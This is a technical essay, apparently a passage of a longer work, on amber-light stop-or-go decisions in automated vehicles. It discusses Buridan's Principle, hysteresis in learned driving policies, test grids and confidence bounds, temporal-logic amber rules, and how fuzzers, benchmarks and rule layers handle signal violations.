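This works only if, from every starting position and speed, the car can either stop at the line or clear the junction during the amber. The car must therefore be able to clear the junction from a standstill at the line, which requires an acceleration of about 3.6 m/s² for a 15-metre junction, half-metre safety margins and a 3-second amber. With braking of 3 m/s², its speed must also stay below about 18 m/s. The model has no speed limit. A car travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) that is just too close to stop would clear the junction in time by speeding up to 74 km/h, so a 54 km/h limit would bring the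 dilemma back.

The published program also contains an error. For a car already past its stopping point, the braking formula gives a positive number, which passes the test for stopping and would make the car accelerate. Sherman and colleagues acknowledge that their outline still needs a formal proof.

### Lamport's principle

The general form of the argument comes from *Buridan's Principle*, by the computer scientist Leslie Lamport (1984). The paper starts from the old story of an ass that starves halfway between two bales of hay because it has no reason to prefer either. Lamport's principle is that nothing can be guaranteed to make a discrete choice, such as left or right, within a fixed time if the choice depends on a continuously varying quantity.

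Lamport's main example is a driver at a railway crossing who can't decide whether there is time to cross before the train. The driver starts, hesitates, and perhaps switches between brake and accelerator several times. Lamport compares this with the milder indecision that most readers will have felt as a traffic light changed. Such indecision arises when either choice would be acceptable, as it is in the option zone at an amber light.

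In a later note on *Buridan's Principle*, Lamport says that at traffic lights he is unable to decide for a fraction of a second whether to stop or go, and that he suspects such indecision causes serious accidents. He offers no crash data, and the paper calls the question open. *Science* rejected the paper after one reviewer called it philosophically important and another suspected it was an elaborate joke. *Foundations of Physics* published it in 2012.

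Lamport argues that giving the driver a default, such as stopping whenever the choice is unclear, does not solve the problem. The driver would still have to decide whether the choice is unclear, which is another discrete decision with its own boundary.

### A sharp threshold

A computer seems to avoid this problem more easily. It stores the distance to a limited number of digits, compares it with 42 metres, and gets a yes or a no after a fixed number of steps. The rule switches abruptly from stopping to going, so premise 1 fails and no starting distance produces an in-between choice.

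Lamport accepts that digital circuits normally work this way, because they read voltages that have already settled at one of two levels. But a circuit can hover between 0 and 1 when the computer takes input from outside, for instance when it converts a camera's signal into digits or reads a message that arrives while it is checking for one. In a well-designed circuit, the chance that it is still hovering falls exponentially with time, so engineers make the computer wait a little longer before using the result.

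That wait makes almost no difference at an amber light. Suppose the chance of hovering falls tenfold every microsecond. After 20 microseconds it is 1 in 10²⁰, and a car at 15 m/s has moved 0.3 millimetres. The principle therefore doesn't imply that a digital controller will dither visibly at amber. If an automated car does dither, the more likely cause is a smooth policy or a program that keeps remaking its decision.

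A vehicle that decides repeatedly using a threshold can keep changing its decision. In *Hysteresis-Based RL*, de Priester, Sanfelice and van de Wouw (2022) trained a simulated vehicle to steer around an obstacle by choosing among five fixed steering commands. The trained policy steered left from one side of a dividing line and right from the other. When they added a small error to the measured position, a vehicle that started on the line kept switching between left and right and drove into the obstacle. Vehicles that started farther to either side got past it.

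At an amber light, a car that holds its speed quickly moves away from the threshold between stopping and going. With a distance error of up to half a metre either way, it crosses the uncertain stretch in less than a tenth of a second. A braking car can stay near the threshold for longer. Suppose the rule is to stop if braking at 3 m/s² is enough, and the car starts exactly at that limit and brakes at exactly 3 m/s². The distance left and the distance needed to stop then shrink together, so the car stays at the threshold all the way to the line, and any measurement error can reverse the decision.

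De Priester and colleagues solved the problem with two policies, one for each side, whose regions overlap. The program keeps using one policy until the vehicle leaves that policy's region, then switches to the other. Engineers call this hysteresis, and it works as long as the overlap is wider than the measurement error. A car at an amber light could decide to stop if that requires braking at no more than 3 m/s², and abandon the stop only if it later requires more than 5 m/s². At 15 m/s, those limits correspond to stopping distances of 37.5 and 22.5 metres, so an error of half a metre couldn't reverse the decision.

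### A random choice

The car could also choose at random when stopping and going are nearly equally good. This works in the option zone, where either choice is safe, but it doesn't help in the dilemma zone, where neither choice is within the car's normal limits.

The controller must also make its random choice only once per amber. Some trained policies, including one of the two that Kumar and colleagues tested, draw a random action at every step. If such a policy braked at 3 m/s² on half of its draws during amber and held its speed on the rest, the car would slow at about 1.5 m/s², which is again a middle course between stopping and going.

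Random noise does not remove the problem in principle. Lamport compares the undecided driver to a ball on a knife edge. Vibrations prevent anyone from deliberately balancing the ball, but they are as likely to hold up a falling ball as to topple a balanced one.

### More time

Lamport describes a driver who is heading for a tree in the middle of the road and can slow to a stop, then take as long as necessary to choose a side. This works because the road has room on both sides of the tree. A car at a traffic light can only move along its lane, and slowing down uses up the time it needs to get across.

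Waiting without braking also uses up the distance available for stopping. *The Irrational Machine* (2025) describes a fault called paralysis, in which a robot keeps comparing two nearly equal routes and never takes a step. That robot is on a grid and stands still while it compares, whereas a car travelling at 15 m/s keeps moving. If the car needs 42 metres to stop when braking at 3 m/s², then at 45 metres it has a fifth of a second before it can no longer stop at that rate.

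An MIT lecture slide, *Everyday Metastability*, poses the problem of a driver who must never run a red light, block the junction, or slow down while the light stays green. One suggested strategy is to check the light once, at a calculated distance, and go only if it is steadily green. This is sound practical advice, but no strategy can guarantee success. The car stops if the light changes early enough and gets through if it changes late enough, so by continuity some moment of change leaves it partway across the junction.

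### One network against two levels

In *Deep Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving with Distinct Behaviors*, Chen, Wang and Tomizuka (2018) argued that a single neural network has difficulty learning two behaviours as different as stopping and passing, because it tends to respond smoothly. They tested this by comparing one network with a two-level design.

In the two-level design, an upper network takes as input the car's speed, its distance from the line and the time until the light turns red. It chooses between a "stop" module and a "pass" module, each a network with six layers of 32 units. The chosen module sets the acceleration, between −5 and 3 m/s², 50 times a second. The upper network's choice can last for many of these steps, so commitment to one decision is built into the design.

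Each simulated approach started at 8 to 12 m/s and 5 to 60 metres from the line, with 3 or 10 seconds until red. Amber lasted 3 seconds. The overall reward deducted points for four things:

| Deduction | Weight |
|---|---|
| Squared difference between the car's speed and 10 m/s | 2 |
| Squared acceleration | 1 |
| Any reversing speed | 50 |
| Speed divided by distance from the line when the light turns red, if the car hasn't crossed | 20,000 |

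The reward functions for the pass and stop modules had the same first three terms but ended differently. The pass module lost points for failing to cross, and the stop module lost points for ending too far from the line on either side. Distance has opposite signs in different places in the printed formulas, so at least one formula must contain a misprint.

Chen and colleagues first trained each module for 2,000 rounds, with 200 simulated approaches per round. They then trained the upper network with the finished modules for 150 rounds. The single network trained for 5,000 rounds and still earned clearly less reward than the upper network and modules together.

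Chen and colleagues also plotted speed, distance and acceleration for 2,000 test approaches. The two-level controller's points formed two widely separated groups, one for stopping and one for passing. The single network's points lay in the middle, with a long tail of cars that crossed the line. Chen and colleagues concluded that the single network always tried to pass, and so often broke the rule when little time remained. For the complete controllers, they reported only average rewards and this plot, with no count of red-light entries.

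The reward doesn't seem to have pushed the single network towards passing. If a car is travelling at 10 m/s and is 45 metres from the line 3 seconds before the light turns red, holding speed loses about 13,300 points. Accelerating as hard as possible loses more than 250,000 and leaves the car 1.5 metres short of the line at 19 m/s. Braking gently enough to stop at the line loses only about 8,000 by the time the light turns red, so there was a better policy that training had not found.

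### Was the comparison equal?

The figure of 150 rounds for the two-level controller leaves out the training of its modules. With that included, the controller had 4,150 rounds, slightly fewer than the single network's 5,000.

The two-level controller also had an advantage in training, because its designers had already divided the task in two. Each module trained on its own goal without interference from the other, while the single network had to learn both behaviours from one reward.

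The starting positions made this harder. A car could get through from all of them with 10 seconds left, and from about 70% of them with 3 seconds left if it accelerated fully. If the two times were equally common, a car could get through in about 85% of approaches, which encouraged the single network to learn passing first. Chen and colleagues didn't test a single network with a balanced set of starts, or one that had first practised stopping.

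The experiment is still good evidence that a single network can settle into one behaviour when the task needs two. De Priester and colleagues give a similar explanation, that it is hard to train a network whose outputs vary continuously to make a sudden jump. The experiment is weaker evidence that only a two-level design can solve the problem.

The starts also contain no true dilemma zone. Even at 12 m/s with braking of only 3 m/s², a car can stop in 24 metres, while its passing distance is 36 metres. Without a reaction delay, a dilemma zone would exist only at speeds above 18 m/s. Chen and colleagues mention violations that no controller could avoid, such as when a car at 15 m/s is 10 metres away with a tenth of a second left, but that car is faster than any of their stated starts and has far less time. The two-level controller learned to choose between stopping and passing when at least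 one was possible, and the experiment doesn't show what it would do when neither was.

### Later policies with more than one mode

A policy is multimodal if it can give high probability to two different actions, such as braking and holding speed, and low probability to everything between them. *Learning Intractable Multimodal Policies with Reparameterization and Diversity Regularization* (2025) noted that most leading reinforcement-learning algorithms still output either one action or a bell curve with a single peak.

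Islam and Huber (2025), in *Categorical Policies*, trained policies that first pick one of several modes and then an action suited to it. This resembles the 2018 design, except that the modes are learned in training rather than set by the designer. The policies learned faster than single-peaked ones on a standard set of simulated control tasks, none of which involved traffic lights.

In *Multimodal Action Diffusion for Robust End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Rodríguez-Vidal, Porres and colleagues (2026) trained a network on expert driving to propose ten combinations of throttle, steering and brake at each step. The proposals sometimes split between throttle and brake, and averaging them would make the car coast. The researchers instead chose the proposal with the smallest average distance to the others, which normally belongs to the largest group of similar proposals.

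In simulated drives, this choice earned a driving score of 82.9, compared with 78.3 for averaging and 75.2 for a single random proposal. The average of several sensible actions is also sensible in most driving situations, but not at an amber light in the option zone.

Their controller still decides afresh at every step. If five proposals are for braking and five are for throttle, the majority could change from one step to the next. When the researchers had the controller follow several steps of a predicted sequence before planning again, the driving score fell almost to zero. A car that has decided to stop at a line should therefore keep to that decision but continue correcting its braking, rather than follow a fixed list of pedal positions.

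A single-peaked policy can sometimes produce two different behaviours too. *Gaussian Distillation of Flow Policies* (2026) gives a constructed example in which 128 simulated runs start from the same point and small random differences grow over time, so that some runs pass an obstacle on one side and some on the other. An amber light leaves only a few seconds for such differences to grow, and a car that starts on a middle course between stopping and going may already be in the junction before it settles on either.

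Other planners compare each new plan with the last. *Some Modifications to Our End-to-End UAV Planner* (2026) describes a drone whose network decides independently on each camera frame, and suggests choosing the good candidate path closest to the previous one. *Don't Shake the Wheel* (2025) applies a similar idea to cars and adds a measure of how well successive plans agree. If a car was already braking for an amber light, staying close to the last plan would favour continuing to brake.

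### What a time threshold costs

Autoware waits a set time before responding to a stop signal to guard against flickering, which its documentation calls "chattering". During the wait, it treats the signal as permission to pass. The documentation doesn't give a default length for this wait.

The table shows the effect of adding such a wait to the automated car's other delays, which total 0.3 seconds. The car is travelling at 15 m/s towards a light with a 3-second amber, and it brakes at no more than 3 m/s².

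| Added wait | Distance covered while waiting | Stopping distance | Resulting zone | Braking needed from 45 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 m | 42 m | Option, 3 m | 2.8 m/s² |
| 0.1 s | 1.5 m | 43.5 m | Option, 1.5 m | 2.9 m/s² |
| 0.2 s | 3 m | 45 m | Neither | 3.0 m/s² |
| 0.5 s | 7.5 m | 49.5 m | Dilemma, 4.5 m | 3.4 m/s² |
| 1 s | 15 m | 57 m | Dilemma, 12 m | 4.4 m/s² |

A short wait before responding to an amber light can be worthwhile. Suppose the camera software checks ten images a second and mistakes green for amber in one of every hundred. If the errors are independent, requiring two amber images in a row cuts false alarms to one in 10,000, and the car travels 1.5 metres during the extra wait. But low sun or a dirty lens can spoil many images in a row, and then waiting slightly longer helps little.

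The threshold filters only the colour of the signal, so a car with a steady amber reading can still switch between stopping and going if it keeps repeating a distance test near the boundary. Remembering the decision, with separate limits for making and abandoning it, solves this without delaying the first choice.

The policy trained by Kumar and colleagues has no such memory. In one test run, the car accelerates sharply for a moment during amber and then brakes smoothly to a stop. The policy's output changes because the car's speed and distance have changed. The researchers explain that the car realises it can't cross in time, but the policy doesn't receive the remaining amber time, so it can't have detected that time was running out.

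The run ended lawfully, but a burst like this closer to the line could leave the car too little room to stop. If a car at 12 m/s accelerates at 2 m/s² for half a second, it covers 6.25 metres and reaches 13 m/s. It then needs 28.2 metres to stop at 3 m/s², instead of 24. In total, the hesitation adds more than 10 metres to the distance the car needs to stop.

### When to break a commitment

The vehicle should change its decision when new facts emerge, such as a pedestrian stepping out, a queue blocking the far side of the junction or a road that turns out to be icy. A slightly different estimate of the same distance isn't a good enough reason to change it.

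In *MomADv2*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a similar distinction into a driving planner. Their earlier system always reused its previous plans, which kept the path steady but could mislead the car when its instructions changed. The new version reuses a stored plan only if the route command is the same and the camera sequence is unbroken, and gives the stored plan less weight if it differs much from the current one. Over 6-second plans, the average collision rate was 15.6% lower than with the earlier system. The tests covered driving in general, so they don't show how much this would help at an amber light.

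A car that has decided to go can still stop before the line for only a short time. At 15 m/s, with a 0.3-second delay and emergency braking at 8 m/s², it needs 18.6 metres to stop. If it was 45 metres from the stop line at amber onset, it will be too close to stop after about 1.8 seconds. After that, it should still brake for a person in the road, because a slower impact does less harm. If the only change is that the light has turned red early, it should keep going, because braking would leave it in the junction for longer.

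There are fewer good reasons to abandon a stop. After one second of braking, the car in the opening example can no longer cross before red without accelerating hard. But if its tyres have so little grip that it will slide into the junction anyway, releasing the brakes and clearing the junction may be safer, provided the way ahead is empty.

When a driver is closing in from behind, a car that has decided to stop can often keep to that decision and make room by braking less hard. Easing the braking from 6 to 5 m/s² at 15 m/s lengthens the stop by 3.75 metres. The car may stop with its front over the line, which some amber laws forbid, but it stays out of the path of cross traffic if the junction begins far enough beyond the line.

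## Testing whether behaviour near the boundary is consistent and lawful

A car may keep to its decision throughout one amber light but decide differently at the next, even from the same position and speed. Testers therefore have to compare many approaches to the lights as well as watch each one. They also have to judge consistency and lawfulness separately, because a policy can meet one standard and fail the other.

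### How to measure consistency

A tester can set a simulated car travelling at 15 m/s, turn the light amber at a chosen distance from the line, and record whether the car stops or goes. Three numbers then describe how consistent the policy is:

- the share of identical runs that end in the same decision, which should be 100%
- the number of times the decision changes as the starting distance grows at a fixed speed, which should be one, from going to stopping
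- the length of road over which a small sensor error can change the decision, which should be short and lie around that one switch

The decision should vary only over a short range of distances, whose length depends on sensor error. At 15 m/s with a 0.3-second delay, a car that stops whenever braking at 3 m/s² is enough will switch between stopping and going at 42 metres. An error of half a metre in the measured distance moves the switch by the same amount. An error of 0.2 m/s in the measured speed moves it by about 1.1 metres, because each extra metre per second adds 5.3 metres to the stopping distance. The decision can therefore reasonably vary between about 40 and 44 metres. If sensor errors of this size also change it at 55 metres, something is wrong with the policy.

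From some starting distances, a continuous policy must do something between stopping and crossing, so some runs end in neither a proper stop nor a proper crossing. Testers need a separate category for runs in which the car enters on red or stops past the line.

A policy that goes whenever the car is within 60 metres would do well on all three measures. With a 3-second amber, the car would also enter on red from any distance between 45 and 60 metres.

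A policy can also be lawful but inconsistent in California, where the amber rule is permissive. Suppose amber lasts 5 seconds and, whenever the car is between 42 and 75 metres away, the policy chooses at random, once per amber, whether to stop or go. The car either stops comfortably or crosses before red, so every run is lawful, but the driver behind can't predict what the car will do. In Queensland, the same policy would break the law on about half of those approaches.

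### The test grid

The boundary between stopping and going depends on more than speed and distance, so a useful test varies at least six things:

| Variable | Values | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 5 to 20 m/s, every 2.5 | 7 |
| Distance at amber onset | 1 to 150 m, every metre | 150 |
| Amber length | 3, 4 and 5 s | 3 |
| Gradient | 5% downhill, level, 5% uphill | 3 |
| Hardest braking the tyres allow | 8, 5 and 3 m/s² | 3 |
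| Following vehicle | None, 1 s behind, 2 s behind | 3 |

This comes to 85,050 runs. At 10 seconds each, they would take almost 10 days in a simulator that runs in real time, or under two and a half hours in one that runs 100 times faster. Runs on ice need a longer road, because a car that can brake at only 1 m/s² takes more than 200 metres to stop from 20 m/s.

The test distances have to extend past the boundary at every speed. Petnga and Austin, in *Safe Traffic Intersections*, list speeds of 5 to 30 m/s for their simulation but distances of only 10 to 60 metres. A car at 30 m/s covers 90 metres in a 3-second amber, so it could cross before red from any of those distances if the amber had just begun.

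Their method of combining the variables is more useful. They convert distances and times into ratios, so that one chart covers many speeds and signal timings, and mark the regions where a car can neither stop nor cross in time. A simple version needs only two ratios: the stopping distance divided by the distance to the line, and the distance to the line divided by the passing distance. The car is in the dilemma zone if both are above 1 and in the option zone if both are below 1. A policy that has learned the mechanics should switch between stopping and going at about the same place on this chart at every speed and gradient.

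### What to record

A pass or fail result for each run leaves out most of what happened. The tester should also record how long the light had been red when the car crossed the line or, if the car stopped, how far from the line it ended up. Peak deceleration and jerk show whether the stop was harsher than necessary.

Every controller adjusts its braking slightly, so counting reversals requires a definition. One possibility is to count a reversal each time a car moving faster than 2 m/s switches between braking harder than 1 m/s² and braking at less than 0.2 m/s² after its first response to the amber. A car that brakes once and stops would then have no reversals.

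The smallest gap to the following vehicle is meaningful only if that vehicle reacts. *MORE* (2026) explains that in the first version of NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores planned paths in recorded driving scenes, the surrounding vehicles repeat their recorded movements whatever the tested car does. If a human driver went through an amber and the next car followed, the replayed follower will run into the back of a tested car that stops. A better test gives the follower a reaction time of, say, 1.5 seconds and a braking limit of 6 m/s², and records how hard it had to brake.

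### How a test can miss a narrow dilemma zone

With a total delay of 0.6 seconds and a braking limit of 3 m/s², a car at 15 m/s has a dilemma zone from 45 to 46.5 metres. A test that samples every 5 metres, at 45 and 50, misses this zone because the car reaches the line just as the light turns red from 45 metres and can stop from 50. If the tester chose the starting point at random, the test would have a 30% chance of sampling a distance inside the zone.

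The simulator's time step can also hide the zone. If each step lasts a tenth of a second, a policy may wait almost that long before it can respond to a change of light, while the car travels up to 1.5 metres. A simulator that always changes the light at the start of a step leaves out this delay.

Searching for the boundary takes fewer runs than sampling the whole range finely. If the policy goes when the car is 10 metres away and stops when it is 80 metres away, the tester tries the midpoint, keeps the half that contains the switch, and repeats. Ten runs locate the switch to within 7 centimetres. But this search finds only one switch, so if the policy also goes between 60 and 63 metres, the search will probably miss it. The tester should therefore first sweep the whole range at 1-metre intervals and then search around every change.

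### What zero failures can show

Kumar and colleagues' policies had no red-light entries in 128 simulated approaches. If the trials are independent and each has the same probability p of failure, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)¹²⁸. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result at the usual 95% confidence level:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/128) ≈ 2.3%

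Liu and colleagues report that Autoware passed all 40 traffic-signal cases in a simulated driving-licence test, which puts the 95% upper bound on its failure rate at 7.2%. The true rate could still be 1 in 40, and a taxi that met ten ambers a day and failed at that rate would enter on red about every four days. For a large number of trials n with no failures, the bound is close to 3/n, so a tester needs about 3,000 clean trials to show a rate below 1 in 1,000.

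The bound applies only to the mix of situations in the test. If four of the 128 cars were in the dilemma zone at amber onset, as one reconstruction of the starting positions suggests, the bound for that zone is 1 − 0.05^(1/4), or 53%, so the result is compatible with a policy that fails there about half the time.

Simulated approaches are not really independent either. If the policy and the simulator involve no randomness, running the same case 100 times gives the same result every time and adds no information. A grid of test cases is better at showing where a policy fails than how often. To estimate the failure rate, the tester has to sample situations in proportion to how often they occur on real roads.

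### Writing an amber rule in logic

To check 85,000 runs for lawfulness, a computer needs the rule as a formula. Temporal logic extends ordinary logic with words such as "always", "eventually" and "since", and a program can evaluate its formulas on a trace, a record of the car and the signal at each time step. A restrictive amber rule could be

always: if (amber since (amber onset and can stop)), then not crossing the line

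The part in brackets is true if the light has been amber ever since an onset at which the car could stop. A separate formula forbids crossing on red. "Can stop" replaces the law's "can stop safely", and the program can't evaluate it without numbers for the delay τ and the deceleration a:

can stop: d > vτ + v²/2a

*Road Traffic Law Adaptive Decision-making for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2022) notes the same difficulty with legal phrases such as "safe distance". Its example of a traffic-light rule covers only red, which needs no such number.

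In *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff translated the German amber rule with help from court decisions, legal commentaries and lawyers. They set the braking deceleration at 4 m/s². Ignoring any delay, a car at 15 m/s has to stop if it is more than 28 metres away. At 3 m/s², the limit would be 37.5 metres, so a car that drives on from 35 metres breaks the rule only if the deceleration is set at 4 m/s².

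Their formula also seems to contain a loophole. It forbids crossing on amber only if the car has been able to stop at every moment since the light turned amber. Suppose a car is 40 metres away at amber onset and holds its speed. After 0.8 seconds it is 28 metres away and can no longer stop at 4 m/s². The prohibition then no longer applies, so the car can cross on amber without breaking the formula, although it could easily have stopped at onset. Testing "can stop" only at amber onset closes the loophole.

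About 18% of vehicles in Maierhofer and colleagues' simulation broke the combined rule for red and amber lights, mostly by stopping slightly too late. The formula can still detect this error because a car moving slowly is able to stop until just before it crosses the line. The simulated drivers behaved randomly, so the percentage doesn't apply to real drivers.

### Driving software tested against traffic law

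*LawBreaker* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2022) tested two versions of Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, against Chinese traffic law. The program measures how close each run came to breaking a rule, which is called the robustness value. For example, if the speed limit is 90 km/h and the car reached at most 85 km/h, the value is 5. The program then repeatedly changes the weather or the positions and speeds of other vehicles in the scenarios that came closest, until the car breaks the rule.

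Both versions of Apollo broke the amber rule, and both crashed in runs where they broke it. In one run, Apollo rushed through although it had enough room to stop. In another, it had already reached the line when the light turned amber, but it hesitated and crossed on red. A policy without commitment would make the same two errors, but here they occurred in full driving software.

It is unclear how many of the other amber violations were real errors, because the formula uses fixed distance and time limits. If the light is amber and the stop line is less than 3.5 metres ahead, the car must come almost to a standstill within three time steps. At 15 m/s, that would require braking at about 32 m/s², four times what tyres can provide. A car braking at 3 m/s² can stop within 3.5 metres only from 16 km/h or less. The formula therefore counts nearly every car that crosses at speed on amber as a violator,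 which matches only the strictest reading of China's rule.

*LLM-Based Semantic Modeling and Cooperative Evolutionary Fuzzing for Traffic Violation Scenario Generation* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to turn traffic laws into test scenarios. In its example, any car that hasn't crossed the line when the light turns amber and keeps moving commits a violation. The tool made Apollo break all ten of the rules tested, in an average of 5.1 minutes each. But a car travelling at 15 m/s that is 5 metres from the line when the light changes can't stop before the line, so a violation under this rule doesn't necessarily mean the driving system is at fault.

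Newer tools find more violations. *ROMAN* (2026) reports 56% more violations on average than LawBreaker, and *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports significantly more traffic-light violations by Apollo than an earlier tool found. These counts measure how well a tool searches for violations, so they can't be converted into a rate of failure on the road.

### How benchmarks score amber

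Researchers compare most driving policies on a few public benchmarks, and these largely ignore amber. Version 2.0 of the CARLA simulator's leaderboard multiplies a car's score by 0.7 for each red light it runs, and its check ignores lights that aren't red. The standard score of nuPlan, a planning benchmark built on recorded driving, covers collisions, progress, speed and comfort but has no term for signals. Waymo's Sim Agents challenge scores simulated drivers on how closely they resemble recorded ones, so going late at amber counts as realistic if the recorded drivers did it.

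NAVSIM's first version has no traffic-light term either. The second multiplies the score by one, which *DriveVLA-M0* (2026) lists as either 0 or 1. According to *FPD-Drive* (2026), this term checks whether the car crosses a stop line at a red light. A car that crosses a tenth of a second after the light turns red therefore scores zero, but crossing just before the change is not penalised, even if the car could have stopped.

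Stopping can still lower the score. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) lists the weights for the rest of the score, of which progress has 5 out of 16. Suppose a car at 12 m/s is 30 metres from the line at amber onset, in the option zone. Over NAVSIM's four-second plan, it covers 48 metres if it drives on and about 27 if it stops. If the reference plan drives on, stopping loses about 13 points out of 100. A developer who uses this score to train a policy or choose between policies will favour driving on, which is unlawful under a restrictive rule.

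The second version includes one measure of consistency, which compares plans made at successive moments and penalises differences in acceleration and jerk. A car that wavers between stopping and going can therefore lose up to 2 of the 16 weights, which is less than the 13 points it would lose by stopping.

NAVSIM also does not penalise some of the violations that matter most here. *PlanWAM* (2026) explains that if the recorded human driver scored 0 on any term, the evaluator sets that term to 1 for the policy. This makes sense where a mapping error makes normal driving look illegal, but it also means that if the human misjudged an amber and entered on red, a policy that does the same loses no points.

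### A rule layer over a learned policy

A developer can also enforce the formula on the road by adding a rule layer, which checks each plan the driving software produces and changes it if it would break a rule. *REDriver* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024) adds such a layer to Apollo. If a plan's robustness value falls below a chosen threshold, the layer finds the earliest moment this happens and adjusts the quantity that affects the value most, such as the car's speed or position. The check takes less than 2.5 milliseconds on average, during which a car at 15 m/s moves about 4 centimetres.

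One study took three scenarios known to cause violations, ran each 100 times, and counted how often the car obeyed the traffic-light law. A higher threshold makes the layer intervene earlier.

| Junction | Apollo alone | Best threshold | Highest threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double-lined | 40 | 99 | 81 |
| Single-direction | 18 | 96 | 24 |
| T-junction | 45 | 55 | 39 |

The large gains at the first two junctions are little evidence of how Apollo behaves at amber, because the law covers all three colours and Apollo's failures there came from waiting at green when it should have gone. At the T-junction, Apollo's own emergency stop command sometimes overrode the layer. An improvement from 45 to 55, using the best of 13 thresholds, could be due to chance. At the highest threshold, the layer changed plans that needed no correction, which removed most or all of the benefit at two of the junctions.

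The layer also has no model of how the car moves. In the published example, the plan puts the car 8 metres short of the line after six seconds and just past it, on red, after eight. The layer moves the six-second point back by 7.7 metres and leaves the eight-second point unchanged. The repaired plan has the car average 1.7 m/s in the two seconds before the six-second point and 8.3 m/s in the two seconds after it, and the car still crosses on red. The method can work only because Apollo keeps making new plans for the layer to correct. At amber, where the result depends on whether the car can brake hard enough, a layer needs to account for the car's braking limit.

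Sometimes no plan obeys every rule. *Diagnosis and Repair for Synthesis from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2016) describes a simulated car waiting in the middle of a junction to turn left when the signal turned red. No control input satisfied all its rules, so the program kept the traffic-light rule and loosened the limits on speed and acceleration. Finding this repair took 5 seconds, longer than most amber lights last. A car in the dilemma zone has the same problem if its rules forbid both entering on red and braking harder than 3 m/s², so the designer must decide in advance which rule to relax.

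A layer could avoid the conflict by acting before amber. *No More Traffic Tickets* (2025), a tutorial on making automated vehicles obey traffic rules, includes fail-safe planning, in which the car always keeps a safe fallback plan ready. On the approach to a green light, that plan has to work even if the light turns amber immediately, so the car must approach slowly enough to have no dilemma zone. This is the most reliable protection, but it can mean slowing down for green lights.

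Relying on training alone avoids these conflicts between a policy and a separate program, and a policy that observes the vehicle behind can learn to brake more gently when that vehicle is close. But only tests can show what the policy has learned. Retraining can change its behaviour anywhere on the grid, so the developer must repeat all 85,050 runs after every update. Moving from California to Queensland would require retraining with a different reward, whereas a rule layer would need one setting changed.

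A safety layer that can override the policy doesn't remove the need for testing. It relies on the same cameras as the policy, so if the software mistakes amber for green, the layer will approve a plan to go. Sun and colleagues assume accurate sensor data. A policy trained with an override may also come to depend on it.

It is probably best to let the layer decide once, at amber onset, whether the car must stop, and let the policy control how it brakes. The number that defines "can stop" is then explicit, and a regulator can inspect it. The layer should rarely intervene after that, and developers should log each later intervention as a failure of the policy, even when the car stops lawfully.
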